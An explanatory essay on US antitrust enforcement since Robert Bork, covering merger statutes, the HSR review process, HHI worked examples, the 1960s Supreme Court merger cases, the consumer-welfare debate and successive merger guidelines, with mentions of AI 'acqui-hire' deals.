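# US Antitrust Enforcement Since Robert Bork and the Review of AI Industry Deals

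## What US antitrust law forbids and how a merger is reviewed

US antitrust law protects competition between businesses. It forbids rivals to agree on prices, limits what a dominant firm may do to keep others out, and allows the government to stop mergers that would weaken competition. Congress wrote the core statutes between 1890 and 1914 in very general words, so their practical meaning has depended on judges and on the officials who decide which cases to bring. Since the late 1970s, both have mostly judged mergers and business practices by whether they harm buyers through higher prices, lower output, worse quality or less innovation. This is called the consumer-welfare standard, and lawyers associate it with Robert Bork, a Yale law professor and later a federal judge, whose book *The Antitrust Paradox* appeared in 1978. Critics argue that enforcement has grown weaker under this standard.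 Since 2024, the debate has extended to deals in which large technology firms hire AI startups' staff and license their technology without buying the companies.

### The statutes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover many ordinary contracts, since even two people who form a partnership stop competing with each other. The Supreme Court therefore decided long ago that only unreasonable restraints are unlawful. Courts accept no justification for a few kinds of agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal enforcers, lists price fixing, market division and bid rigging among competitors. These can also be crimes. Companies can be fined up to $100 million, and individuals can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. The fines can be higher if the gains or losses from the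 crime were larger.

Section 2 applies to a firm acting alone. The U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2011) makes it a felony to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of trade. Size by itself is not illegal. Courts look for a firm that has monopoly power and gained or kept it by shutting out rivals rather than by selling something better.

Neither section does much about a merger that has not yet hurt anyone. Fridman points out in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* that the Sherman Act let the government dissolve monopolists but not challenge mergers that merely make anticompetitive behavior more likely. Congress filled this gap in 1914 with the Clayton Act, whose Section 7 forbids an acquisition if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to push a market toward monopoly.

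Because the law says "may", the government does not have to show that prices have risen or certainly will, only that harm is probable. Early action matters because a court that finds harm has few good remedies left once two companies have combined their factories, staff and software, a problem that the FTC calls "unscrambling of the eggs". But acting early requires a judge to predict a merger's effects, and much of the dispute over merger enforcement is about how much proof of those effects a court should demand.

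Section 7 originally covered only purchases of stock, and companies found ways around it. In one that Fridman describes, a buyer acquired another firm's shares and then quickly merged the two companies, which ended the FTC's jurisdiction. Congress extended the section to purchases of assets in 1950. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024), covers "the whole or any part of the assets" of another business, a phrase that has become important again for AI deals.

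### Who enforces them

Two federal agencies enforce the merger law: the FTC, which is led by a small board of commissioners, and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ). Their powers overlap heavily, but only the DOJ can bring criminal charges, and only the FTC can sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. That act's ban on "unfair methods of competition" covers everything the Sherman Act forbids and somewhat more.

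For most of a century the FTC also had more independence, because a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court ended that protection on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*), so both agencies now answer to the White House.

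Private parties and states can also enforce antitrust law. Private parties harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses and ask a court to stop the practice. State attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal agencies decide, and most states have their own antitrust statutes. In the first half of 2026, states challenged two large media deals, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*: the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of its rival Tegna, and Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. They later settled the Paramount case.

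If the companies contest the suit, a judge decides the case, no matter who sued. Federal judges get little practice with antitrust, which made up 0.3 percent of the civil cases begun in federal courts from 2018 to 2022, according to *The Evolution of Judicial Standards* (Macher, Mayo and colleagues, 2024).

### Markets, market power and concentration

Most merger cases begin with an argument about the relevant market, meaning the products and the area within which buyers could realistically switch if a seller raised its price. Each company's share is smaller when the market is defined more widely. Suppose one company makes half of all construction adhesive. If builders would readily switch to screws if adhesive became more expensive, then screws belong in the market too, and the company's share is well under half.

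Market power is the ability to keep prices higher, or quality lower, than competition would allow, without losing so many customers that the attempt fails. Courts can seldom observe it directly, so they infer it from market shares and from how hard it is for new firms to enter.

A horizontal merger joins competitors. A vertical merger joins a company with its supplier or customer, as when a carmaker buys a brake manufacturer. That purchase leaves the number of competing carmakers unchanged, and the usual worry is that the merged company will refuse to sell brakes to other carmakers or charge them more.

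For horizontal mergers, the standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. The HHI is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. With five equal firms it is 2,000, as the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* illustrates. A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

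Take a market of seven firms in which the firm with 10 percent buys the firm with 7.5 percent.

| Firm | Share before | Square | Share after | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 900 | 30% | 900 |
| B | 17.5% | 306.25 | 17.5% | 306.25 |
| C | 17.5% | 306.25 | 17.5% | 306.25 |
| D | 12.5% | 156.25 | 12.5% | 156.25 |
| E (buyer) | 10% | 100 | 17.5% | 306.25 |
| F (target) | 7.5% | 56.25 | part of E | – |
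| G | 5% | 25 | 5% | 25 |
| **HHI** | | **1,850** | | **2,000** |

The rise is 2 × 10 × 7.5 = 150. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume a merger unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, so they would presume this deal unlawful. They would not have done so under the 2010 guidelines, which set the thresholds at 200 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

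Lawyers call this the structural presumption. The companies can rebut it, for instance with evidence that new competitors would soon enter the market, but the agencies want stronger evidence the further a deal exceeds the thresholds. Courts often cite the guidelines but are free to disagree with them. The test is fairly mechanical, so the presumption would apply in the example even though the merged firm would only tie for second place, far behind firm A.

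The HHI can also understate the harm to competition when a dominant firm buys a very small rival. If a firm with 60 percent of a market buys a startup with half a percent, the HHI rises by only 60 points, even if the startup was the one company likely to threaten the leader in five years. Antitrust lawyers call such a startup a nascent competitor. An agency that wants to stop the purchase has to prove its case without the HHI presumption.

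### From filing to judgment

Until the 1970s companies had no general duty to warn the agencies of a merger, so a merger could be complete before anyone in government had studied it. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires the parties to large acquisitions to report them and wait before completing them. The FTC adjusts the size threshold every year, and since February 2026 it has been $133.9 million (Federal Register, 2026). Between that amount and $535.5 million, a deal is reportable only if the companies are also big enough, as DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds* explains. Above $535.5 million the companies' size no longer matters, though some purchases are exempt at any price.

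Say that firm E offers $600 million for firm F. Both companies file forms with both agencies describing their businesses and their industry, and there is a fee. (In 2025 the FTC introduced a much more demanding form. A Texas court struck it down, and the old one has been back in use since March 2026 while the FTC appeals, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* (2026).) After filing, the companies must wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. During that time the agencies' staffs agree which agency will handle the deal.

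If that agency ends the waiting period early or lets it run out, the companies may close the deal. "The vast majority" of reviewed deals clear this way, according to the FTC's archived *Merger Review* page. If the deal looks troubling, the agency issues a second request, a demand for internal documents and data that opens an in-depth investigation. Firm E's purchase, with its HHI of 2,000, would be an obvious candidate for a second request.

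The companies cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied with the second request and a further waiting period, usually 30 days, has passed. Meanwhile, investigators may interview customers, rivals and the companies' own staff, sometimes under oath. The companies and the agency often agree to extra time. In 2026 the DOJ began offering a narrower, "targeted" version of the second request. In Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, lawyers at the firm Paul Weiss read this as a friendlier signal to business.

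The investigation can end in four ways. The agency may close it, or negotiate a settlement, typically one in which the companies sell the overlapping part of the business. The companies may abandon the deal once they see that a lawsuit is coming. Otherwise, the agency may sue. It cannot block a deal on its own. According to the FTC's guide to the process, companies are free to complete the deal at the end of the waiting period unless a court order stops them.

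The DOJ challenges mergers in federal district court, where it seeks a permanent injunction, an order that forbids the deal for good. The FTC used to run two cases in parallel. It asked a federal judge for a preliminary injunction to put the deal on hold, and it tried the merits before its own administrative court. Macher and colleagues observe that the injunction case often decided the outcome. Companies that lost it tended to abandon the deal rather than hold it together through a long second trial, and the FTC might drop its case if it lost.

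In 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave up the in-house trial for mergers. The first big test was the case against Henkel, the German maker of Loctite adhesives, which had agreed to buy the rival brand Liquid Nails for $725 million. The FTC sued in December 2025. On August 14, 2026, after a seven-day trial, a federal court in New York permanently blocked the purchase (FTC, 2026).

William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, called the change "a serious mistake" in ION Analytics' *FTC dropping administrative route likely to lengthen litigation, reopen ‘one agency’ question*, arguing that the specialized tribunal was one of the main reasons to have a separate FTC. Other lawyers in the same article expect longer trials but little difference in results. A permanent injunction formally requires more proof than a preliminary one, but the defense lawyer Hill Wellford argued that judges already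 knew a preliminary injunction would probably end the deal and weighed the evidence accordingly.

These steps apply only to deals that companies have to report. Section 7 itself has no minimum deal size, and the agencies can investigate and sue over acquisitions worth less than $133.9 million, acquisitions exempt from reporting, and acquisitions that closed years ago. In January 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said this power extends to deals in which a company hires a startup's whole staff and files nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). When a deal isn't reported, the agencies get no advance warning or waiting period.

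### Four meanings of "weaker"

People who say that antitrust enforcement has become weaker can mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Some people say antitrust law now has a narrower goal. A court that considers only the effect on buyers will allow a merger that lowers prices and drives small rivals out of business, while a court that also wants to preserve many independent firms might block it, even if the two agree on every fact about the merger.

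Others mean a heavier burden of proof, where the goal is the same but the government needs more evidence to win. Firm E's purchase of firm F is likely to be blocked if market shares are enough evidence, but it may well be allowed if the agency must also predict the price increase and disprove every claim that new competitors will enter. Economists disagree about whether the burden has grown. Orley Ashenfelter and two co-authors wrote in 2014 that it had "dramatically increased" by the late 1980s. Macher and colleagues, who quote that judgment, examined merger challenges and trials from 1982 to 2021 and concluded that the courts had moved in the agencies' favor.

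Of the possible meanings of weaker enforcement, a fall in the number of cases brought is the easiest to count and perhaps the hardest to interpret. Agencies may sue less because they have less money or are less willing to litigate, or because the law is strict and companies no longer attempt the worst mergers. The share of cases won is not a much better guide. Companies and agencies tend to resolve the clear cases without a trial, which leaves the close ones for the judge. An influential 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein predicted that each side would win about half of those close cases, whatever the legal standard.

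Finally, the agencies may hear about fewer deals. Congress raised the reporting threshold in 2001, which cut the number of filings without changing what Section 7 forbids. Companies can also structure a deal so that, in their view, no report is due. In 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of the roughly seventy employees of the AI startup Inflection and paid the company $650 million, most of it for a license to its technology. Fridman writes that neither company filed a notice. A deal like that may be open to challenge under Section 7 and still close before the agencies have looked at it.

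## From the 1960s to 1978: merger law built on market shares, and Bork's case against it

The merger law that Bork attacked dated mostly from 1950, when Congress amended Section 7 through the Celler-Kefauver Act. The amendment extended the law from purchases of stock to purchases of assets. Congress also deleted the 1914 language about whether a deal reduced competition between the buyer and the company it bought, so that the section would plainly cover vertical mergers and mergers between firms in unrelated businesses, as well as mergers between rivals.

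The Supreme Court gave its first detailed account of the amendment in *Brown Shoe Co., Inc. v. United States* (1962). Chief Justice Earl Warren reviewed the hearings, reports and debates and found that their dominant theme was fear of a "rising tide of economic concentration". A House committee had calculated that mergers between 1940 and 1947 had absorbed companies worth $5.2 billion, or 5.5 percent of the assets of all manufacturing corporations. Members of Congress also wanted to keep industry under local control and to protect small businesses.

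The alarm over concentration may have been exaggerated. In a 1966 dissent, Justice Potter Stewart pointed out that a study published while the bill was pending had found that the mergers of the 1940s had only slightly affected concentration, and that two FTC economists later accepted this finding. But Congress had acted on the fear and wanted to stop concentration in its "incipiency", before the Sherman Act would apply. It set no numerical limit. Supporters said the law would still allow two small firms to merge to compete with larger ones, or a healthy firm to buy a failing one.

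### Three mergers and their market shares

Brown made about 4 percent of the country's shoes and Kinney made half a percent. Kinney mattered more as a retailer, but its 400-plus stores in more than 270 cities sold only 1.6 percent of the nation's shoes.

The Court condemned the merger on two grounds. The vertical ground was that Brown had a record of buying store chains and then stocking them with its own shoes. Wohl, a chain Brown bought in 1951, got 12.8 percent of its shoes from Brown before the purchase and 32.6 percent by 1955. Other manufacturers were buying stores too, and Warren feared that independent shoemakers would run out of places to sell. The horizontal ground concerned cities where both companies had stores. In 118 of them, the two together sold more than 5 percent of men's, women's or children's shoes. In Dodge City, Kansas, they sold nearly 58 percent of women's shoes.

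Under almost any theory of merger law, the merger would be easy to object to in Dodge City, but much harder where the combined share was only five percent. Warren reasoned that if the Court approved this merger, it might have to approve similar ones by Brown's competitors, until a few companies ran the trade. He also observed that a chain with its own factories could undercut independent shops. He accepted that consumers benefited from some of this, and wrote that the law protects "competition, not competitors". Two sentences later he wrote that Congress had foreseen "occasional higher costs and prices" from keeping industries fragmented, and had chosen decentralization anyway.

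In 1963 the U.S. Supreme Court gave the government a simpler way to prove that a merger was unlawful. *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* concerned a merger between the second and third largest banks in the Philadelphia area. The new bank would have held at least 30 percent of commercial banking in four counties, and the combined share of the two largest banks would have risen from 44 to 59 percent. Justice William Brennan thought that a full economic inquiry into every merger would overwhelm judges and leave companies unable to plan. His opinion established the structural presumption, under which a merger is unlawful if it gives one firm an "undue percentage share" of the market and significantly increases concentration, unless the evidence clearly shows that it is not likely to harm competition.

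In 1963, a merger rule based on market shares was fairly orthodox economics. Brennan did not say how far below 30 percent the presumption might reach, but he noted that several scholars wanted stricter tests. Carl Kaysen and Donald Turner had suggested 20 percent, and so had George Stigler, later one of the best-known economists of the Chicago School. The Chicago School was a group of economists and lawyers, including Bork, who argued from price theory that much antitrust enforcement harmed consumers.

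The banks answered that 40 other banks would remain, that a bigger bank could compete with New York banks for large loans, and that Philadelphia's economy needed one. The Court rejected these arguments. It said that Congress had forbidden anticompetitive mergers, "the benign and the malignant alike", and that judges were not equipped to weigh a city's development against lost competition. Brennan's opinion put less emphasis than Warren's on protecting small sellers. The small businesses he worried about were mostly the banks' customers, who had to borrow locally. In a footnote, he wrote that one test of a competitive market is "whether consumers are well served".

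The strictest of the three decisions was the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Von's Grocery Co.* (1966). Von's and Shopping Bag were the third and sixth largest grocers in Los Angeles in 1958, with 4.7 and 4.2 percent of sales. By 1960, when they merged, their combined share was 7.5 percent. The trial judge had found no reasonable probability of harm to competition, but the Court reversed. Justice Hugo Black relied on the fall in the number of single-store grocers, from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961, and on a long list of acquisitions by chains. He wrote that the basic purpose of the 1950 act was to prevent concentration by "keeping a large number of small competitors in business".

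Judges did not use the HHI in these cases, but it allows a comparison with the current thresholds.

| Merger and market | Combined share | Approximate rise in HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Kinney, US shoe production | 4.5% | 4 |
| Brown and Kinney, women's shoes in Dodge City | 57.7% | 1,603 |
| Philadelphia National and Girard, banking in four counties | at least 30% | 450 |
| Von's and Shopping Bag, Los Angeles groceries (1958) | 8.9% | 39 |

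Today the agencies presume harm only if a merger raises the index by more than 100 and either the index ends above 1,800 or the merged firm has more than 30 percent of the market. The Los Angeles merger fell well short on all three measures. No grocer there had more than 9 percent of sales even after the merger, so the index could not have reached 900.

Stewart's dissent in *Von's* anticipated much of what Bork would say. He accused the majority of merely counting competitors. The leading chain's share had fallen from 14 to 8 percent in ten years, and 173 new chains had appeared between 1953 and 1962. None of the acquisitions on Black's list was of a grocer with only one store, so they could not explain why such grocers were disappearing. Stewart attributed their disappearance to the car and the supermarket. But the United States (1966) had reported in its reply brief that the four largest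 grocers' share of sales in Los Angeles County rose from 24.6 to 30.3 percent between 1958 and 1963. The merger itself probably caused much of that rise, since by Justice Byron White's count it added more than four points to the top four's share.

The only consistency Stewart could find in Section 7 cases was that "the Government always wins". Richard Posner, later a leading member of the Chicago School, argued the government's side in *Von's*.

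### What Bork thought Congress intended

Bork set out his alternative in a 1966 article on the legislative intent behind the Sherman Act, and then at length in *The Antitrust Paradox*. The paradox he described was that a law meant to promote competition was protecting inefficient firms from it. He would have kept the bans on price fixing and on deliberate attempts to drive out rivals. He would have allowed all mergers except horizontal ones that left fewer than three significant rivals. The Los Angeles grocers would have passed that test easily, and the Philadelphia banks probably would have too.

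Bork first argued that when Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, it gave the courts one goal, the welfare of consumers. He concluded that a judge who accepted higher prices to save small shops was making policy without authority.

Robert Lande disputed this in 1982, arguing that Congress was mainly concerned about the transfer of wealth from consumers to firms with market power. On that view, an overcharge is wrong in itself, even if the economy as a whole is no poorer. Daniel Crane, in *The tempting of antitrust*, offers what he calls a modest defense of Bork. He thinks critics have put too much effort into the congressional debates, because Bork's case rested mainly on the words of the statutes, the need to read them as a consistent whole, the most persuasive earlier judges, and judicial restraint.

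That defense works better for the Sherman Act than for mergers. A different Congress rewrote Section 7 in 1950, and its record is full of concern for local ownership and small business. The Senate committee wrote that the bill was "not intended to revert to the Sherman Act test". Bork's best reply is that the text of Section 7 forbids acquisitions that may lessen competition and does not mention small firms. A reader who goes by the text alone has good reason to reject Black's opinion in *Von's*. But the text does not mention efficiency either, and nothing in it requires a court to approve a merger that raises prices on the ground that the companies gain more than their customers lose.

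### Consumer welfare and total welfare

Bork did want courts to approve such mergers. Herbert Hovenkamp points out in *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* that Bork used "consumer welfare" for the combined gains of consumers and producers, and called it "merely another term for the wealth of the nation". This is the total-welfare standard, which allows a merger if the sum of those gains rises, even if consumers lose. Few dispute this reading, and Crane, while defending Bork, describes his goal as economic efficiency "disguised as consumer welfare".

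Bork's earlier writing was closer to the ordinary meaning of the phrase. In 1966 he treated "impact on output" as the "primary criterion" for judging a business practice. More output normally means lower prices, so that test usually favors buyers. Hovenkamp argues in a 2022 article for ProMarket, an antitrust website based at the University of Chicago, that Bork changed his mind after reading a 1968 essay by the economist Oliver Williamson.

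Williamson asked what should happen when a merger creates market power and also cuts costs. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and competition keeps its price at $10. Customers buy 100 units. A merger then cuts the unit cost to $8, but the merged firm now faces little competition and raises the price to $11. Sales fall to 90 units.

Consumers pay $1 more for each of the 90 units they still buy, a loss of $90. They also give up 10 units that they valued at between $10 and $11 and used to get for $10. If demand is a straight line, they lose an average of 50 cents on each of these, or $5 in all, which brings their total loss to $95. The firm used to break even and now earns $3 on each of 90 units, so it gains $270.

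The merger is unlawful under the consumer-welfare standard, because buyers are $95 worse off, but lawful under the total-welfare standard, because the firm's $270 gain exceeds their loss by $175. The $90 that moves from buyers to the firm cancels out, so the net gain can also be calculated as the $180 saved ($2 on each of 90 units) minus the $5 lost on units that nobody buys any more.

The $5 is so small that a cost reduction of 6 cents a unit would outweigh it and justify the 10 percent price increase. Williamson calculated that, with typical demand, a 4 percent cut in costs would offset a 20 percent rise in price. A court that applied this reasoning would rarely block a merger that produced real savings.

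There is a reasonable argument for ignoring the $90, since nothing in the example shows that the firm's owners need the money less than its customers do. Williamson treated such transfers as neutral in economic analysis. Bork also expected competition to pass producers' gains on to consumers eventually.

Hovenkamp objects mostly to the model's assumptions. The model assumes perfect competition before the merger, but firms whose mergers worry the agencies usually charge well above cost already. If the product in the example had cost $7 to make before the merger and still sold for $10, each of the 10 lost sales would also cost the firm $3 in profit. The saving needed to break even would then rise from about 6 cents a unit to 39 cents.

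In the model, the savings also apply to the whole market's output. If two firms with 20 percent each merge and the remaining firms also raise their prices, every buyer pays more, but only 40 percent of the output becomes cheaper to make. In the modified example, the merged firm would then have to save about 97 cents a unit for the merger to pass. A $2 saving would still be enough, but the generalization that small savings justify large price increases no longer holds.

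It is also unclear where the savings would come from. Economies of scale usually come from making more, but the merged firm in Williamson's model makes less. In Bork's own illustration, output falls by about half while the price rises by about a third, so the firm has to spread its fixed costs over about half as many units. Hovenkamp describes one way a merger could produce economies of scale even as output falls. Two firms each make 40 units of each of two products, and after merging they make 70 units of one product in the first plant and 70 of the other in the second. Each plant has a longer production run even though total output has fallen from 160 units to 140. He regards such cases as possible but unusual.

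When a merger's savings are large enough to keep the price at or below $10, buyers do not lose and both standards allow it.

### Why Bork expected most mergers to be efficient

Bork believed that most of the practices courts condemned saved money, and he doubted that many, apart from plain price fixing, did real harm. He thought this was especially true of vertical mergers. In the Chicago School's reasoning, a shoemaker that buys a chain of shops does not gain by stocking them with shoes that customers don't want. If it stocks its own shoes, the manufacturers it displaces can sell to the shops it used to supply. Common ownership may also make distribution cheaper and can replace two profit margins with one.

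Brown's president testified in *Brown Shoe* that Kinney was moving into shopping centers in richer neighborhoods, would need better shoes there, and might buy them from Brown. Warren took this as part of the proof that Brown would force its shoes into Kinney's stores, while Bork's followers would see an ordinary reason for a manufacturer and a retailer to combine.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave critics a more careful theory of vertical harm in 1983. A firm can sometimes raise its rivals' costs by taking control of something they need. If one manufacturer owns the best shops, its competitors may have to use worse ones or may sell too little to run their factories efficiently, and then they can no longer hold its prices down. But the theory requires the shops to be scarce. Kinney sold 1.6 percent of the country's shoes, and there were about 70,000 other places to sell them. On those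 facts the Chicago School's argument is more convincing, but it would be much weaker if a buyer acquired the only supplier of an essential part.

Bork accepted that very large horizontal mergers could create market power. For smaller ones, he wanted the law to assume efficiencies. He argued that nobody could prove them case by case, so companies should not have to try. He differed here from Williamson, whose trade-off requires measuring the savings and comparing them with the harm.

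Hovenkamp agrees that the full comparison would be extremely hard. A court would need to know the change in price, the change in output and the savings in both fixed and variable costs. He would therefore make the companies prove their savings, show that they could not achieve them without the merger, and show that customers will be no worse off. One of the Philadelphia banks' claims would have failed the second test. The banks said they had to merge to follow their customers to the suburbs, and the Court answered that they could open branches there.

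If efficiencies are as hard to prove as Bork thought, who must prove them will decide many cases. Hovenkamp considers this question of proof the more important part of Bork's influence. He writes that few antitrust cases have depended on the choice between consumer and total welfare, and that much more has depended on how readily judges believe evidence of harm and of savings.

### The cost of mistakes

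Courts that predict the effects of mergers will sometimes be wrong. Bork's other beliefs imply that blocking a good merger is a worse mistake than allowing a bad one. The savings from a good merger are lost for as long as the ruling against it stands, whereas a merged firm that charges too much will attract new competitors, who bring prices down. Frank Easterbrook, another member of the Chicago School, made the best-known version of this argument in 1984. He added that a mistaken ruling against a practice becomes a precedent and discourages every other firm from using it.

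The harm a merger can do depends on how quickly new competitors arrive. In Los Angeles new grocery chains opened every year, often founded by people who had succeeded with a single store, so an overpriced supermarket would not have lasted long. In the Philadelphia area only one new bank opened in the ten years to 1961, and at the end of that period it held a third of one percent of deposits. Opening a bank required government permission, and if a merger had raised prices, customers would have waited a long time for new competitors to bring them down.

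Hovenkamp thinks Bork relied far too much on the long run, since many markets have resisted new entry even while the firms in them earned high returns. Mergers are also harder to undo than bad precedents, which a court can later abandon. In 1950, the Senate committee had written that requiring certainty of harm would be incompatible with stopping restraints early, which means it expected the law to block some mergers that would have turned out to be harmless.

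Not all defenders of the consumer-welfare standard share Bork's view of errors. Petit and Radic (2024), in *The Superiority of the Consumer Welfare Standard*, argue that evidence about consumers reduces mistakes in both directions, because it can show that a practice that looks restrictive harms nobody or that one that looks innocent raises prices. They accept that this leaves businesses with less certainty, the concern that led Brennan to prefer a simple presumption.

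### Whether Bork changed the law's purpose

Writers in the New Brandeis movement, who want antitrust to limit concentrated private power as well as high prices, hold that Bork and his allies replaced the purpose of antitrust law with their own. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, has written that the Chicago School set the law on a "radically new course". Crane also describes a large change, from a populist suspicion of big business to a mild constraint on a small set of practices. He attributes Bork's success partly to timing. *The Antitrust Paradox* came out during high inflation, when a policy that promised lower prices had obvious appeal, and the Supreme Court borrowed the book's language a year later.

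Petit and Radic call this story a fable. They trace concern about prices back to English law of the early seventeenth century, when Sir Edward Coke listed the evils of monopoly as higher prices, lower quality and the ruin of people driven from their trade. In its 1911 decision against Standard Oil, the Supreme Court named the power to fix prices, the power to limit production and the danger of worse quality. The phrase "consumer welfare" also predates Bork's book. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith used it in 1954, and Ralph Nader and Mark Green in 1973, to mean something close to low prices and high output.

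This evidence shows that Bork did not invent the concern for consumers, but not that consumers were the only concern. Petit and Radic concede that the older cases shifted back and forth. Coke's third evil was an injury to producers, and in 1897 the Supreme Court worried about "small dealers and worthy men" even if prices fell. Black and Stewart, on opposite sides in *Von's*, quoted the same 1945 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Black cited its statement that the antitrust laws aimed to preserve small units "in spite of possible cost". Stewart quoted the warning on the next page that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins".

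Critics of the older law thought that inconsistency was reason enough to choose one goal. In *Consumer Welfare & the Rule of Law*, Elyse Dorsey, Manne and colleagues (2020) argue that jurists and economists of all political views had come to reject tests based on size or on several social aims because the results were incoherent. Their account suggests that the movement was too broad for Bork's book alone to have started it.

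Harvard scholars were part of that movement, although they had also helped to build the law of the 1960s. Donald Turner, whose 20 percent threshold Brennan cited, headed the Antitrust Division when it argued *Von's*, and his name is on the government's brief. In the 1970s he and his Harvard colleague Phillip Areeda became leading advocates of judging business conduct by its economic effects. William Kovacic, the former FTC chairman, argued in 2007 that the modern law on dominant firms is a "double helix" of Chicago and Harvard ideas. The Harvard scholars had less faith than Bork that markets would correct themselves. They favored cautious rules largely because they doubted that judges and juries could apply complicated ones well.

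## From 1979 to 2010: how the consumer-welfare standard entered court rulings and agency guidelines

The Supreme Court began to retreat from its merger decisions of the 1960s four years before *The Antitrust Paradox* came out. In *United States v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1974), the government challenged a merger between two leading coal producers that would have left the two largest firms with about half of the industry's sales. That was more than enough to block the merger under the reasoning of *Von's*. But one of the merging companies had little coal left in the ground and had already promised it to customers under long-term contracts. Its past sales exaggerated its ability to compete for new customers, so the Court let the merger stand. The justices accepted that market shares can misrepresent competition and that companies may try to prove it, though they did not announce a new purpose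 for the law.

*Continental T.V., Inc. v. GTE Sylvania Inc.* (1977) was closer to Bork's argument. Sylvania, a small television maker, let its dealers sell only from approved shops. A 1967 precedent made such limits automatically illegal. The federal appeals court for the western states declined to apply it, citing Bork's 1966 article for the view that the Sherman Act "had as its goal the promotion of consumer welfare", as quoted by The Sling, an antitrust policy website. The Supreme Court affirmed and overruled the precedent. It reasoned that the limits weakened competition among Sylvania's dealers but could help Sylvania compete with bigger brands, since a dealer who does not fear being undercut by a neighbor has more reason to advertise and offer repairs. From then on, courts would judge such limits under the "rule of reason", based on evidence of their effects.

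### How the Supreme Court adopted the phrase

In *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), a woman who had bought a hearing aid sued the manufacturers for fixing prices. The statute on damages requires an injury to "business or property", and the companies argued that a shopper who overpays has not suffered one. The Court ruled for her. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription", and cited Bork's book.

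Crane calls this a landmark statement and thinks the Court relied mainly on Bork's argument for it. According to The Sling, the full paragraph is much less certain. Burger was answering a narrow question about who may claim damages, and he did not choose between Bork's meaning of consumer welfare and the ordinary one. The result fits the ordinary meaning better, because the shopper's injury was an overcharge, which Bork counted as a neutral transfer from buyer to seller. Burger may also have needed little persuading, since he had already objected in a 1972 dissent, quoted in Hovenkamp's article for ProMarket, that a new automatic prohibition would harm "the welfare of consumers".

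The standard soon affected even the rule against price fixing. *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1979) concerned two organizations that sold "blanket" licenses to perform millions of songs for a single fee. CBS called this price fixing, and it literally was, since composers who could have competed were selling at a joint price. The Court declined to treat it as automatically illegal. Justice White asked whether the practice would nearly always reduce competition and output, or whether it made the market more efficient. Thousands of broadcasters and nightclubs could not negotiate separately with thousands of composers, so a joint license probably increased the amount of music people could lawfully play.

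In 1984 the Court also used the same test to strike down the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limits on televised football, which had raised prices and reduced the number of games on air. *The Goals of Antitrust* (2021), a defense of the new approach, lists the Sylvania, hearing-aid and football rulings among the steps that made antitrust coherent, and leaves aside whether the right goal is consumer welfare or total welfare. The courts could also leave that question open, because conduct such as a price-fixing agreement that saves no costs fails both standards.

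### The example merger under three sets of guidelines

The agencies had to be more specific, because companies wanted to know which mergers the government would oppose. William Baxter, a Stanford law professor who headed the Antitrust Division under President Reagan, replaced the division's 1968 guidelines with the Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines*. The new guidelines introduced the HHI and a way to define markets. For example, investigators imagine that one firm sells all construction adhesive and raises its price by 5 percent. If the increase would lose money because too many builders would switch to screws within a year, the investigators add screws to the market and repeat the test with both products.

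Baxter's department described the harm from market power as a transfer of wealth from buyers to sellers together with a misallocation of resources. This was broader than Bork's view because it counted the transfer as harm. The text was otherwise close to Bork. In a footnote, the department said that weighing "non-competitive concerns", such as a failing company's importance to its town, was inconsistent with the antitrust laws. It also said it was unlikely to challenge any merger that left the HHI below 1,000, which would have covered the Los Angeles grocers' merger.

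In the first section's example, a firm with 10 percent of a market buys one with 7.5 percent, raising the HHI by 150 points, to 2,000. The three main sets of guidelines treat this merger as follows.

| Guidelines | Range that covers the example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Above 1,800, with a rise of 100 or more | Department "likely to challenge" |
| 1992 | Above 1,800, with a rise of more than 100 | Presumed likely to create or enhance market power |
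| 2010 | 1,500 to 2,500, with a rise of more than 100 | No presumption, but possible concern and often closer scrutiny |

The HHI thresholds stayed the same in 1992, but they mattered less. Under the 1982 text, most evidence other than concentration was relevant mainly in close cases, except evidence that new firms could enter easily. The DOJ and the FTC treated concentration as the start of a longer inquiry in their *1992 Merger Guidelines*. Companies could overcome the presumption with evidence about how firms in the market compete, entry, cost savings or the likely failure of one of the merging firms. A DOJ official, quoted in *Thirty-One Merger Policy Questions Still Lingering after the 1992 Guidelines*, welcomed this as a move away from "the wooden application of structural criteria".

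The 1992 guidelines also dropped a rule about dominant firms. In 1982 the department had said it would probably oppose a market leader's purchase of any firm with at least 1 percent of the market, if the leader had at least 35 percent and about twice the share of the next firm. Without that rule, a leader with 40 percent can buy a firm with 1 percent and not trigger the presumption, because the purchase adds only 80 points to the HHI.

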